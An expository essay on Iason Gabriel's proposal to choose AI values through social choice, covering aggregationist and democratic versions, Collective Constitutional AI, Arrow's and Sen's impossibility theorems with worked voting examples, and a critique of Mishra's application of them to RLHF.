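# Iason Gabriel's social choice route to AI values and the impossibility theorems

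## What does Gabriel propose when he turns to social choice?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. The technical part is working out how to build values into a machine, and the normative part is deciding which values to build in and who gets to choose them. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at Google DeepMind, works on the normative part. One of his suggestions draws on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences or judgments into one collective decision. Economists and political scientists use the theory to analyse elections and public policy. Its most famous results are theorems about the limits of any such method, and Gabriel recognised that they pose a difficulty for anyone using the theory to settle the values of AI.

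In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks whether people who continue to disagree about morality can choose principles for AI fairly. He does not look for the one true moral theory because, even if someone found it, other people would still hold different views, many of them reasonable, and evidence and argument would not persuade them all. Building the theory into a powerful AI would impose it on them. He offers three ways to choose principles fairly instead.

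The first route is to look for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people already accept, each for their own reasons. Gabriel's best candidate is human rights, though the rights with the widest support are mostly prohibitions and leave a lot undecided. The second route uses John Rawls's veil of ignorance to find the principles people would choose if they did not know who they were or what they believed. Gabriel thinks they would probably choose safety and some human control, and perhaps limits on the gap between AI's winners and losers. The third route uses social choice to try to combine people's actual views fairly, including where they disagree.

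### How people's views reach a model today

Developers now mostly use two methods, often together. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses many such picks to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a single numerical score $r$. Developers usually assume that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, so the annotator is equally likely to pick either answer if the scores are equal, and picks A about 88% of the time if A scores 2 points higher. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

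The other method uses a constitution, a written list of principles. As Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, the model drafts answers, criticises and revises them against the constitution, and learns from the revised versions. It then writes new answers, an AI grades them against the constitution, and the grades are used to train a reward model.

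Either way, the views of many people have to be combined into one score or one document. A constitution makes this problem easier to see but doesn't solve it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that somebody still has to decide whose principles go in and what happens when principles conflict.

### Adding up preferences in real time

Gabriel describes two versions of the social choice route. In the one he calls "aggregationist", an AI would continually collect data about people's ethical preferences, combine those preferences, and act on the result. For example, an AI that allocated hospital beds would keep updating its estimate of what the public thinks about age, urgency and waiting time, and its decisions would change as public opinion changed.

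Gabriel first objects to using people's preferences as the input to social choice. People want things that hurt them, out of addiction or ignorance. They also have preferences about how others should live, such as about a neighbour's sex life, and some of their preferences are plainly malicious. Preferences also adapt to hardship. Someone who has had little all their life may learn to ask for little, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. An AI that faithfully served that person's stated wants would help keep them in hardship.

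Adding up people's satisfaction raises another problem, because an AI that maximizes the total ignores how it is distributed. If a policy gives nine people 2 units each and takes 10 from a tenth, the total rises by 8, so the AI would adopt it.

A designer can patch some of these problems by adding a term for equity, or by counting only "ethical" preferences or only the desires people would have if they were rational and well informed. Gabriel grants that such repairs may help. But well-informed people can still want to hurt others, and each filter brings in a standard from outside the preferences. The second problem is probably more damaging, since much of the method's appeal was that nobody would have to supply such a standard.

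Individuals are also inconsistent. The same person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or give different answers when the same choice is reworded. Even if better surveys fixed this, Gabriel's next difficulty would remain. The impossibility theorems of Kenneth Arrow and others assume that every person has a perfectly consistent ranking, and still show that no aggregation rule (a procedure that turns everyone's rankings into a collective one) can meet a short list of mild-looking conditions.

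Gabriel ends his case against this version with a point from Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, is arguing with people who hope to leave the ethics to society as a whole. One of his targets is "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. Baum's answer is that society has no single view to find. It has many possible aggregate views, and which one the AI arrives at depends on three decisions:

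- Standing: whose views count?
- Measurement: how does the AI find out what those views are?
- Aggregation: how does it combine them?

The choice of who has standing, meaning whose views count, can by itself change a great deal. If a self-driving car learns how to drive from its passengers, the people who breathe its exhaust have no standing. Baum cites a study in which the programming of self-driving cars made a 13% difference to the energy they used per mile. The choice also matters for children, since about a quarter of living humans are under 15, and for future generations, who may vastly outnumber everyone alive and cannot answer a survey. The designer can't leave the AI to work out who should count, because it would have to consult somebody first, just as women in the United States first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

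Baum's point doesn't really follow from the impossibility theorems, though Gabriel presents it as if it did. The three questions would remain without Arrow's theorem, and they apply to a referendum as much as to a machine that infers preferences from behaviour. Baum later raised another worry in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. If an AI acts on society's aggregate values, people have a reason to manipulate the aggregate, and at the extreme they could change who makes up the society, through fertility policy or even genocide.

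### Voting on principles

Gabriel's other version, the "democratic" one, gives up the continuous adding up. People would instead discuss and vote on the principles themselves, and the AI would follow the ones they chose. Gabriel (2020) had already called democratic methods "more promising still" in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, a January blog post published some months before the paper of the same name. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, a study of Gabriel's second route, points out that principles are also easier for people to understand than a huge dataset of choices in particular cases, so people can judge them in public.

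Gabriel takes much of the structure of his proposal from Mahendra Prasad of the University of California, Berkeley. In a 2018 chapter, Prasad argued that social choice is a necessary tool for alignment because humans disagree about ethics. Gabriel adopts his idea that an AI's rules come in tiers, and that people can delegate the low-level ones. The top tier, which Prasad thought of as the AI's "constitution", sets its basic goals and how it governs itself, and needs a stronger kind of endorsement. Prasad's chapter appeared some years before Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made constitutions a training method.

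Gabriel did not adopt the more specific half of Prasad's proposal, which recommends approval voting. Under this rule, each voter marks every option he or she could accept, and the option with the most marks wins. Prasad (2019), in *Rational group decision-making*, gives the example of three friends choosing a pizza. Two prefer pepperoni to cheese but would eat either, and the third will eat only cheese. A majority prefers pepperoni, but cheese wins under approval voting because all three accept it. Prasad thinks that majority rule was always about consent, and that approval voting avoids the paradoxes of majority preference. It avoids them only if voters don't change their existing marks when an option is added. Prasad also thinks voters should be honest, knowledgeable and independent of one another. Where they are not, as in a class of three-year-olds who copy the local bully, no method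 of counting votes will fix the result.

Gabriel has several reasons for putting principles to a vote. Majority voting respects people's autonomy because more of them live under rules they themselves endorsed, and giving each person one vote expresses equality. He puts particular weight on legitimacy. Even if a philosopher could show that a principle is justified, Gabriel thinks that people's actual acceptance of it through a vote makes it binding in a way it otherwise would not be. He allows that weaker forms of AI may not need this legitimacy, but systems that make decisions on a national or international scale may.

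The remaining reason, that groups often decide better by voting, fits less well with the rest of the paper. Its best-known support is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right about a true-or-false question, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. But the theorem assumes there is a right answer, and Gabriel began by giving up the search for the right moral theory. Baum similarly objects that appeals to the wisdom of crowds require a standard, independent of the crowd, for judging that the crowd did better. The argument may still work for factual matters, such as what a proposed principle would do in practice. For the choice of values, the case for social choice has to rest mostly on autonomy, equality and legitimacy.

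Gabriel himself raises the next difficulty, which is how best to vote, in what forum, and whether individuals or states get the ballots. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) counts a collective decision as democratic when the people taking part stand as equals at some crucial point in it, but this helps only once we know who those people are. If people vote on these matters, they also need a rule for that vote, and then a rule for choosing that rule. This can matter in practice. Suppose that 60% of a group want to decide things by simple majority and 40% want a two-thirds threshold. The group will keep whichever of the two rules it already uses, because 60% is enough to retain simple majority but not enough to replace a two-thirds threshold.

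Gabriel replies that public discussion could compare the proposals and win support for those that do best. He adds, following Sen, that there will probably never be a perfect system and that crafting the rules is an art. This does not stop the regress, because a discussion has to end at some point and something has to count as having decided it. But it means the rules don't have to be perfect to be acceptable. No country derived its electoral system from first principles, and people accept the systems they have partly because they can change them. So it matters a lot whether a vote on AI principles could be repeated. Gabriel has his own reason to want repeatable votes, since he warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality.

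### A trial with a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried something close to the democratic version under the name Collective Constitutional AI. They recruited about 1,000 Americans who were roughly representative of the adult population. On Polis, an online platform for large discussions, participants voted to agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add new statements for others to vote on. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic's staff then merged duplicates, rewrote the remaining statements as principles for a public constitution, and trained one version of a model on that constitution and another on the company's own.

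The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the model with the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

The trial shows that a public vote can shape a model's values without necessarily making the model worse. But the organisers had answered Baum's three questions before anyone voted. They gave standing to American adults and measured their views by asking them to agree or disagree with statements. To aggregate the votes, they used Polis, which sorted voters into two groups by their voting patterns, and kept statements that did well in both. They dropped a statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another that put individual liberty ahead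 of collective welfare, because neither had enough agreement. This is a sensible way to avoid imposing one group's view on the other, but it leaves the deepest disagreement out of the document, so the voters gave the model no instructions for when liberty and welfare conflict. Leaving out such disagreements looks more like Gabriel's first route, overlapping consensus, than his third, social choice.

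OpenAI later ran an exercise the other way round, using the public's views to review a text it had already written. In August 2025 it reported that it had asked more than a thousand people around the world to judge model answers, and had compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages and left others alone. Because the company wrote the text and decided what to change, it is hard to see this as the kind of endorsement that Gabriel hoped would make principles binding.

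### From votes to agreements

Even after a well-run vote, the people who lost must live with an AI that follows principles they rejected. André Steingrüber and Kevin Baum (a different Baum) discuss this problem in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025). A common argument for democracy is that it prevents illegitimate coercion, but Steingrüber and Baum doubt that democratic alignment can easily do so. They lean toward combining expert judgment with public input, with safeguards against any one party monopolizing AI. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov are more pessimistic in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025). They examine crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI, and conclude that where reasonable people disagree about morality, none of these methods gives a controversial answer enough justification or political legitimacy.

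Another group of critics objects to using preferences as the input to aggregation. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) want AI to follow standards that people have agreed on despite their different preferences, so that a standard's authority comes from the fairness of the agreement. They note that Gabriel had argued similarly. The objection plainly applies to the aggregationist version. It applies less strongly to the democratic one, because people who discuss principles before voting give each other reasons, although the ballot records only which principle they preferred. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a different paper, tries to keep the reasons by drafting a constitution from annotators' choices, their written explanations of those choices, and their general statements about how AI should behave.

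Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the possibility that people will reach no agreement is less worrying than it looks, because people can shape which agreements are feasible and have good reason to negotiate away at least the worst outcomes. That seems right for catastrophes, but it is less reassuring for the ordinary disputes that people invented voting to settle.

Gabriel himself has moved toward agreement. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), which he wrote with Vafa Ghazavi, still lists social choice as one of two main proposals for more general AI systems. In *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel 2025), a talk that shares its title with a paper he wrote with Geoff Keeling, the central idea is the fair treatment of claims. On this view, an AI's makers must be able to justify how it operates to the people it affects, who hold different beliefs about value. It is not enough for the AI to follow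 its user's intentions or to be helpful, honest and harmless. The right target for alignment is whatever principles come out of fair processes. A vote could be one such process, but the thesis as he states it there doesn't require one.

The paper by Levine and colleagues, which Gabriel co-wrote, is more definite and gives social choice a new role. It takes the contractualist view that AI should act on the agreements people would reach under fair conditions. Real negotiation among everyone affected is the most accurate way to find those agreements, but it also takes the most resources. The paper therefore proposes that an AI use less demanding substitutes when the stakes allow, such as simulating the bargain or following a rule that an earlier bargain produced. Citizens' assemblies are a form of actual bargaining, so they are among the most demanding methods. Gabriel's democratic version of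 social choice thus becomes one tool among several, for new situations that call for a definite agreement.

To say what the ideal agreement would be, Levine and colleagues suggest the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the arrangement $x$ with the largest product of everyone's gains:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x)$$

Here $\Delta u_i(x)$ is how much better off person $i$ is than without any deal. For two people, gains of 9 and 1 have a larger sum than gains of 4 and 4 (10 versus 8) but a smaller product (9 versus 16), so the second arrangement ranks higher. This answers part of Gabriel's complaint that maximizing ignores distribution. But it still combines individual utilities, and an AI that used it would have to find out what they are. The authors say that much of their account would still hold with a different objective, including one that avoids measuring well-being in numbers.

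Maximising the product also favours people who would do better without a deal. If two people divide 10 units, and without a deal one would have 6 and the other nothing, the product is largest when each gains 2, so the first ends up with 8 and the second with 2. That is an odd ideal of fairness for Gabriel, who once wanted principles chosen behind a veil of ignorance, though it may accurately describe how people bargain. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, a comment from June 2026, Gabriel and Franklin propose a modified version of the framework centred on impartial deliberation. They think it could both identify principles for alignment and guide an AI's moral reasoning efficiently.

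## What do Arrow and Sen prove, and what ways out remain?

The Marquis de Condorcet found the difficulty behind Arrow's theorem in 1785, while he was studying majority votes. Suppose that 23 people rank three options from best to worst:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10), and C to A (15 to 8). This pattern is a Condorcet cycle. Each voter has a consistent ranking but the majority doesn't, so whichever option the group picks, most members would prefer one particular alternative. Voting on two options at a time doesn't help, because the order of the votes then decides the result. If the group votes on A against B first and then on the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with C against A, B wins.

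Three other aggregation rules that look sensible do return a ranking, but each produces a different winner. The Borda count gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it, so C comes first with 25 points, followed by B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places and passes its votes to those voters' next choice. It removes C, which has 6 first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11, so the order is A, B, C. Ranked pairs accepts the majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. It keeps C over A and B over C, drops A over B, and so returns B, C, A.

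### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda studied particular rules. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Arrow worked the other way round. He listed properties that a rule ought to have and asked which rules have all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every profile, meaning every possible list of individual rankings.
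- Social ordering: the result is a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties. It compares every pair of options and never runs in a circle.
- Unanimity (the Pareto condition): if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the collective ranking of A against B depends only on how individuals rank A against B.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose every preference between two options becomes the group's preference, whatever the others think.

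Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions. This conflict does not arise with two options. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, Kenneth May showed in 1952 that majority rule is the only two-option rule that handles every profile, treats voters alike, treats the options alike and responds positively to changes in votes.

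Unanimity has to take the strict form given here. If the condition only forbade ranking B above A when everyone prefers A to B, a rule that ranked all options as tied would satisfy every condition on the list.

IIA is the least intuitive condition, because it compares a rule's results in two different profiles. Suppose the nine BCA voters move A from last place to second. The Borda scores are now 29 for A, 24 for B and 16 for C, so B has overtaken C although no voter has changed their order of B and C. Ranked pairs also violates IIA here, because its ranking is now A, B, C, which reverses A and B. Instant runoff doesn't violate IIA in this case, but it does in another. If the four ACB voters put C first instead, A has the fewest first places and drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom, below B, although no voter has changed their order of A and B.

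### How the proof works

The usual proof shows that any rule meeting the first four conditions must have a dictator. A group of people is decisive for $x$ over $y$ if the collective ranking puts $x$ above $y$ whenever everyone in the group prefers $x$ and everyone outside it prefers $y$. Unanimity makes the whole population decisive for every pair.

A group that is decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair. Suppose group $G$ is decisive for $x$ over $y$, and take a third option $z$. Imagine a profile in which the members of $G$ rank $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$, while everyone else ranks $y$ above both $x$ and $z$ and orders those two in any way they like. The collective ranking puts $x$ above $y$ because $G$ is decisive, and $y$ above $z$ because everyone agrees on that. By transitivity, it puts $x$ above $z$. By IIA, this last comparison depends only on how people rank $x$ against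 $z$, so $G$ is decisive for $x$ over $z$, however everyone else ranks them. A similar profile, in which everyone ranks $z$ above $x$, shows that $G$ is decisive for $z$ over $y$. Repeating these steps a few times covers every pair.

The next step makes the group smaller. If $G$ has at least two members, split it into two parts, $G_1$ and $G_2$, and consider this profile, which has the shape of Condorcet's cycle:

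| Group | Ranking |
|---|---|
| $G_1$ | $x$, $y$, $z$ |
| $G_2$ | $y$, $z$, $x$ |
| Everyone else | $z$, $x$, $y$ |

All of $G$ prefers $y$ to $z$, so the collective ranking puts $y$ above $z$. If it also puts $x$ above $z$, then $G_1$ has prevailed against everyone else, since only its members prefer $x$ to $z$. By IIA, $G_1$ would prevail in every profile with the same preferences between those two, so it is decisive for $x$ over $z$. If the ranking does not put $x$ above $z$, it must put $y$ above $x$, because $y$ is above $z$. Only members of $G_2$ prefer $y$ to $x$, so by the same reasoning $G_2$ is decisive for $y$ over $x$. Either way, a smaller group is decisive for one pair, and therefore for all pairs. Repeating this step, starting with the whole population, eventually leads to a single person, who is Arrow's dictator.

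### Ways out of Arrow's theorem

The political scientist William Riker read Arrow's theorem as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible. Sen thought it showed that rankings alone carry too little information for good social decisions. Riker's reading holds only if all of Arrow's conditions are essential to democracy, and it is hard to believe that IIA is. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) also gives a reason not to be too alarmed by impossibility theorems in general. To single out one rule by its properties, a theorist has to add conditions until only one rule satisfies them all, and at that point one more condition may leave none. It is more useful to ask which condition to relax and what would be lost by relaxing it.

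Sometimes a rule doesn't need to work for every profile. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie along a line and each person has a favourite point on it, liking options less the further they lie from it on either side. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, three bears choose the temperature of their porridge. Papa likes it as hot as possible, Mama as cold as possible, and Baby likes it warm, with hot as second choice. Baby is the median voter, so warm porridge wins.

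This way out does not work for the 23 voters, because single-peaked preferences over three options require an option that nobody ranks last, and each of A, B and C is somebody's last choice. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no arrangement along a line works for Condorcet's three-person cycle either. But if the four ABC voters do not vote, C is nobody's last choice, and the other 19 have single-peaked preferences along the line B, C, A. Majority voting then ranks C first, B second and A third, and C is also the median voter's favourite.

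This way out therefore depends on whether people see the choice along one dimension. There is some evidence that discussion can bring their preferences closer to that pattern. Discussion seems least likely to help when people are dividing something and each cares only about their own share. Sen expects majority rule to be thoroughly inconsistent in such cases. Suppose three people vote on how to divide a cake. Equal thirds lose to a plan that gives the first two people half each. That plan loses to one that gives the second person three quarters and the third a quarter, which in turn loses to equal thirds.

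Giving up IIA is probably a less damaging way out, at least for elections. Arrow defended the condition with the case of a candidate who dies after the voting, arguing that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what people thought of the dead candidate. But IIA is about what happens when preferences change, and nobody's preferences change in that case, so it doesn't support the condition. The political theorist Gerry Mackie gives a good example against IIA from the American presidential election of 2000. IIA requires the comparison of Bush and Gore to be independent of what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, which is reasonable, but also of what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

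One can also keep part of IIA. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives a weaker version that the Borda count satisfies. It lets a rule depend on how many options each voter places between B and C, as well as which of the two the voter prefers. This explains what happened when the nine voters moved A to between B and C without changing their order of those two.

One loses some protection against dishonest voting. In the original profile the Borda count puts C just ahead of B. If two of the nine BCA voters pretend to rank A second, their first choice, B, wins with 24 points to C's 23 and A's 22. If all nine do it, they elect A, their last choice. Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was meant for honest people. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any voting rule that picks a single winner, and under which at least three options can win, is either a dictatorship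 or open to this kind of manipulation in some profile.

Weakening the demand for a consistent ranking achieves much less. Transitivity applies to ties as well as preferences, so if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A must tie with C. Sen showed in 1969 that a rule can meet Arrow's other conditions if ties don't have to be transitive. For example, the group could rank one option above another only if everybody prefers it, and call every other pair a tie. With the 23 voters, this rule leaves all three options tied, so the group still needs another way to choose, such as a lottery. Gibbard found that every rule that meets Arrow's other conditions in this way has a set of oligarchs, who get whatever they all agree on and can each veto anything they oppose. The group can't decide much if there are many oligarchs, but having only a few gives those people special power.

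### Comparing strengths of preference

Sen's remedy is to use more information than rankings contain. Arrow deliberately excluded such information, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", a view many economists shared in the 1940s. With rankings alone, a rule cannot distinguish a voter who slightly prefers A from one whose life depends on A.

Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility persists even when we measure how strongly each person prefers things, if nothing fixes the size of one person's units relative to another's. Suppose Ann's utility is 3 points higher with A than with B, and Bob's is 2 points higher with B than with A. The sum favours A. But if we measure Bob's utility in units half as large, his 2 points become 4 and the sum favours B, although neither person has changed.

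The impossibility disappears if we can meaningfully compare how well off different people are, even if we can only say who is worse off than whom and not by how much. A rule could then rank outcomes by the position of the worst-off person, in the spirit of John Rawls. The comparisons can also be partial. Sen observes that we can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if we can't put an exact number on anyone's feelings.

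It is hard to compare how well off different people are. Sen would look at what people are able to do and be rather than how satisfied they say they are, because people adapt to hardship. This approach suits judging the effects of a tax or a famine better than running an election, where voters who know that strong preferences count for more have a reason to exaggerate.

Grading is a middle option between rankings and numerical utilities. Voters could call each option good, acceptable or poor, and the rule could rank options by their median grade. With an odd number of voters, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. But "good" has to mean much the same to everyone. If people may differ widely in where they set the boundaries between grades, an impossibility closely related to Arrow's applies. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem had left grading out.

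### Sen's liberal paradox

Interpersonal comparison avoids Arrow's impossibility result, but not the one Sen proved himself. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from the complaint that majority rule is illiberal, because people should decide for themselves whether to sleep on their back or their belly, even if most of the community has a preference about it. He turns this into a deliberately weak condition called minimal liberalism, which requires that at least two people each have at least one pair of options, concerning only themselves, where society prefers whichever option they prefer.

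Sen's theorem shows that no rule can satisfy minimal liberalism and unanimity for every profile and always leave society with a best option. The proof doesn't assume IIA or a transitive social ranking, so giving up either one doesn't avoid the result.

Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

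| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Prude has the right to decide whether to read the book and would rather leave it unread, which rules out "Prude reads". Lewd has the same right and would rather read it than leave it unread, which rules out "nobody reads". That leaves "Lewd reads", but both of them prefer "Prude reads", so unanimity rules it out too and no option remains.

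The problem can also arise with more than one book. Suppose one person has the right to decide between $a$ and $b$, and another between $c$ and $d$. The first ranks the options $d$, $a$, $b$, $c$ and the second ranks them $b$, $c$, $d$, $a$. The first person's right puts $a$ above $b$, both prefer $b$ to $c$, the second person's right puts $c$ above $d$, and both prefer $d$ to $a$, which completes a cycle.

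Comparing the strength of people's preferences doesn't help because neither condition depends on that strength. Prude's disgust at the thought of Lewd reading may well be greater than Lewd's pleasure, but a liberal doesn't think this gives Prude a say in what Lewd reads.

### Replies to the liberal paradox

Each man's preferences are partly about what the other reads, much like the preferences about a neighbour's sex life that Gabriel did not want to count. If people cared only about their own affairs, the conflict would go away. But Parikh (2025) notes in *A Model for the Capability Approach* that even sleeping positions can matter to someone else, such as a wife whose husband snores on his back. People also need rights mainly when someone else minds what they do.

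Sen would rather limit unanimity. In the Nobel lecture he argues that liberty and unanimity each have to give way to some extent, depending partly on the trade-offs people endorse. Lewd might enjoy the thought of Prude struggling through the novel and still believe that what Prude reads is none of Lewd's business. In that case his preference for "Prude reads" need not count towards a unanimous verdict, and Lewd reads the book instead. This seems right to me as a description of how tolerant people think, but it requires society to know people's reasons and political values as well as their rankings, and it may lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than another.

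Another reply is that people can waive their rights. Prude and Lewd could sign a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd gives up his claim to it, and both would prefer this to Lewd reading it. But once Lewd has no claim, Prude would rather not read the book. Someone would have to check that he was reading it, and it would be odd for a liberal to want that enforced. Someone who thinks that what others read is their own business may also refuse to offer such a contract, even if he would enjoy the result.

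Robert Nozick and others reject Sen's description of rights as placing one outcome above another in a social ranking. For Nozick, a right lets the person concerned decide certain matters, and society chooses only among the options that remain. What happens to the book then depends on the procedure. If Prude gets first refusal and knows that Lewd will read the book otherwise, he will take it, which violates neither person's rights nor their unanimous preference.

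But the conflict can return if Prude and Lewd each have a copy. Suppose Prude would rather not read his whatever Lewd does, and Lewd would rather read his whatever Prude does. If each does as he likes, only Lewd reads, although both might prefer that only Prude did. Sen accepts that procedures are an important part of liberty, but denies that considering them alone resolves the paradox. Redefining freedom may not resolve it either. Christian List's *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's and faces a version of the same conflict.

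Nozick's followers can accept the result in the two-copy case, since each man did only what he had a right to do. Anyone who also thinks that society should never settle for an outcome when everybody prefers another still has to choose between that principle and the right to decide for oneself whether to read.

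## Does Mishra show that human feedback cannot align an AI with everyone?

Gabriel mentioned the impossibility theorems only briefly. Three years later, Abhilash Mishra, of Equitech Futures and the University of Chicago, applied them to RLHF in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023). He notes that about half of OpenAI's annotators came from the Philippines and Bangladesh, but his argument doesn't depend on who they are. He concludes that even with annotators who perfectly represented a model's users, a developer could not align the model with everyone. Some later writers treat this as settled. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, cite Mishra for the claim that RLHF "must necessarily override personal preferences".

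### The argument

Mishra's annotators compare sequences of prompts and answers. Each annotator $i$ has a reward function $r_i$, which gives a number to every answer in its context, and prefers the sequence with the larger total:

$$\sigma^1 \succ_i \sigma^2 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \sum_t r_i(p^1_t, a^1_t) > \sum_t r_i(p^2_t, a^2_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the prompt at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the answer. Because the totals are numbers, each annotator has a complete and consistent ranking of all the sequences.

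Mishra then assumes that a democratic way of training a model is an aggregation rule over these rankings. He wants this rule to satisfy unanimity, IIA and transitivity, and to have no dictator. Arrow's theorem applies when there are three or more sequences to rank. To apply Sen's theorem, he gives each annotator a "protected domain" of pairs of outputs that differ only in something private to that annotator. His example is a personal definition of harmlessness, such as wanting the model to avoid certain stereotypes about race or gender.

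Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that there is no unique voting rule for training AI through RLHF while treating every annotator equally. He also concludes from Sen's theorem that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible, because a model built democratically will always violate somebody's private ethical preferences.

Mishra therefore proposes that developers publish their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model to outsiders, and preferably all agree on the same rule. Mishra also proposes that they build a family of models, each aligned with a specific group or task, instead of one model for everyone.

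### No rule, or no unique rule?

Arrow proved that no rule meets all his conditions, not that there is no unique rule. Once a developer relaxes one of the conditions, many rules become available, and the difficulty is choosing among them. Many of these rules, including the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs, treat annotators equally. Equal treatment is not one of Arrow's conditions. He does rule out a dictator, but Mishra himself points out that a rule giving all the power to two annotators would meet that condition.

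His voting example supports his conclusion better than the theorem does. Annotators rank three outputs:

| Share of annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1, 2, 3 |
| 45% | 2, 3, 1 |
| 25% | 3, 1, 2 |

Plurality voting, which counts only first places, picks output 2. Instant runoff removes output 3 and transfers its votes to output 1, which then wins by 55% to 45%. Mishra's text reverses the winners, apparently because he swapped the names of the two rules. The mistake doesn't affect his point, since two reasonable rules still pick different winners. The annotators' preferences also form a Condorcet cycle: 55% prefer 1 to 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1. Whichever output the developer chooses, at least 55% of the annotators prefer the same alternative.

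So the case for publishing the voting rule doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem. Two companies could hire annotators with identical views and still end up with different models because they used different rules, and an auditor who didn't know the rules couldn't explain the difference. Publishing the rule is harder than it sounds, though, because developers don't usually hold anything they would call a vote. Their rule is implicit in which comparisons they collect and how they fit the reward model, so a useful model card would have to describe those choices. Mishra admits that it isn't obvious how developers could agree on a single rule, which is Gabriel's problem of voting on how to vote.

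### Can a shared answer be private?

Mishra adapts Sen's example to a model that can give three answers about a political party X:

- Output 1: X is fascist.
- Output 2: X is not fascist.
- Output 3: X has a complicated agenda that fits neither description.

Annotator A ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2 and annotator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that liberal values put output 3 above output 1 and output 2 above output 3, and that this clashes with unanimity. There is no clash with these rankings, because A and B disagree about outputs 1 and 2 and so unanimity doesn't rank that pair. Output 2 satisfies every condition.

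Two changes restore the paradox. B must rank the outputs 1, 2, 3, and A must have the right to decide between 1 and 3, which Mishra's text gives to B. Then A's right rules out output 1, B's right rules out output 3, and unanimity rules out output 2 because both prefer output 1 to it. The flaws in the example don't affect Sen's theorem, but the repaired version is odd because B now most wants the model to call the party fascist, next to deny this, and least to stay neutral.

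A more serious problem is that Sen's rights cover choices that concern only one person, such as what that person reads. If a model gives everyone the same answer about party X, the choice of answer concerns everyone who asks, as well as the party's members, so it is hard to see why A alone should decide. Mishra's other example, a student who does not want to encounter language they consider racist, is more convincing. But the student's claim is about their own conversations with the model, and a developer could respect it without changing what other people see.

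Personalized models can therefore restore the private spheres that a single shared answer removes. Suppose Ann and Ben each have an assistant that can be blunt or neutral about politics. Ann chooses neutral and Ben chooses blunt, and neither overrides the other. If each cares mainly about their own assistant, unanimity holds as well. Unanimity fails if each cares more about the other's assistant, as it does with Prude and Lewd when each has a copy of the book. The developer can still respect both choices by giving up unanimity.

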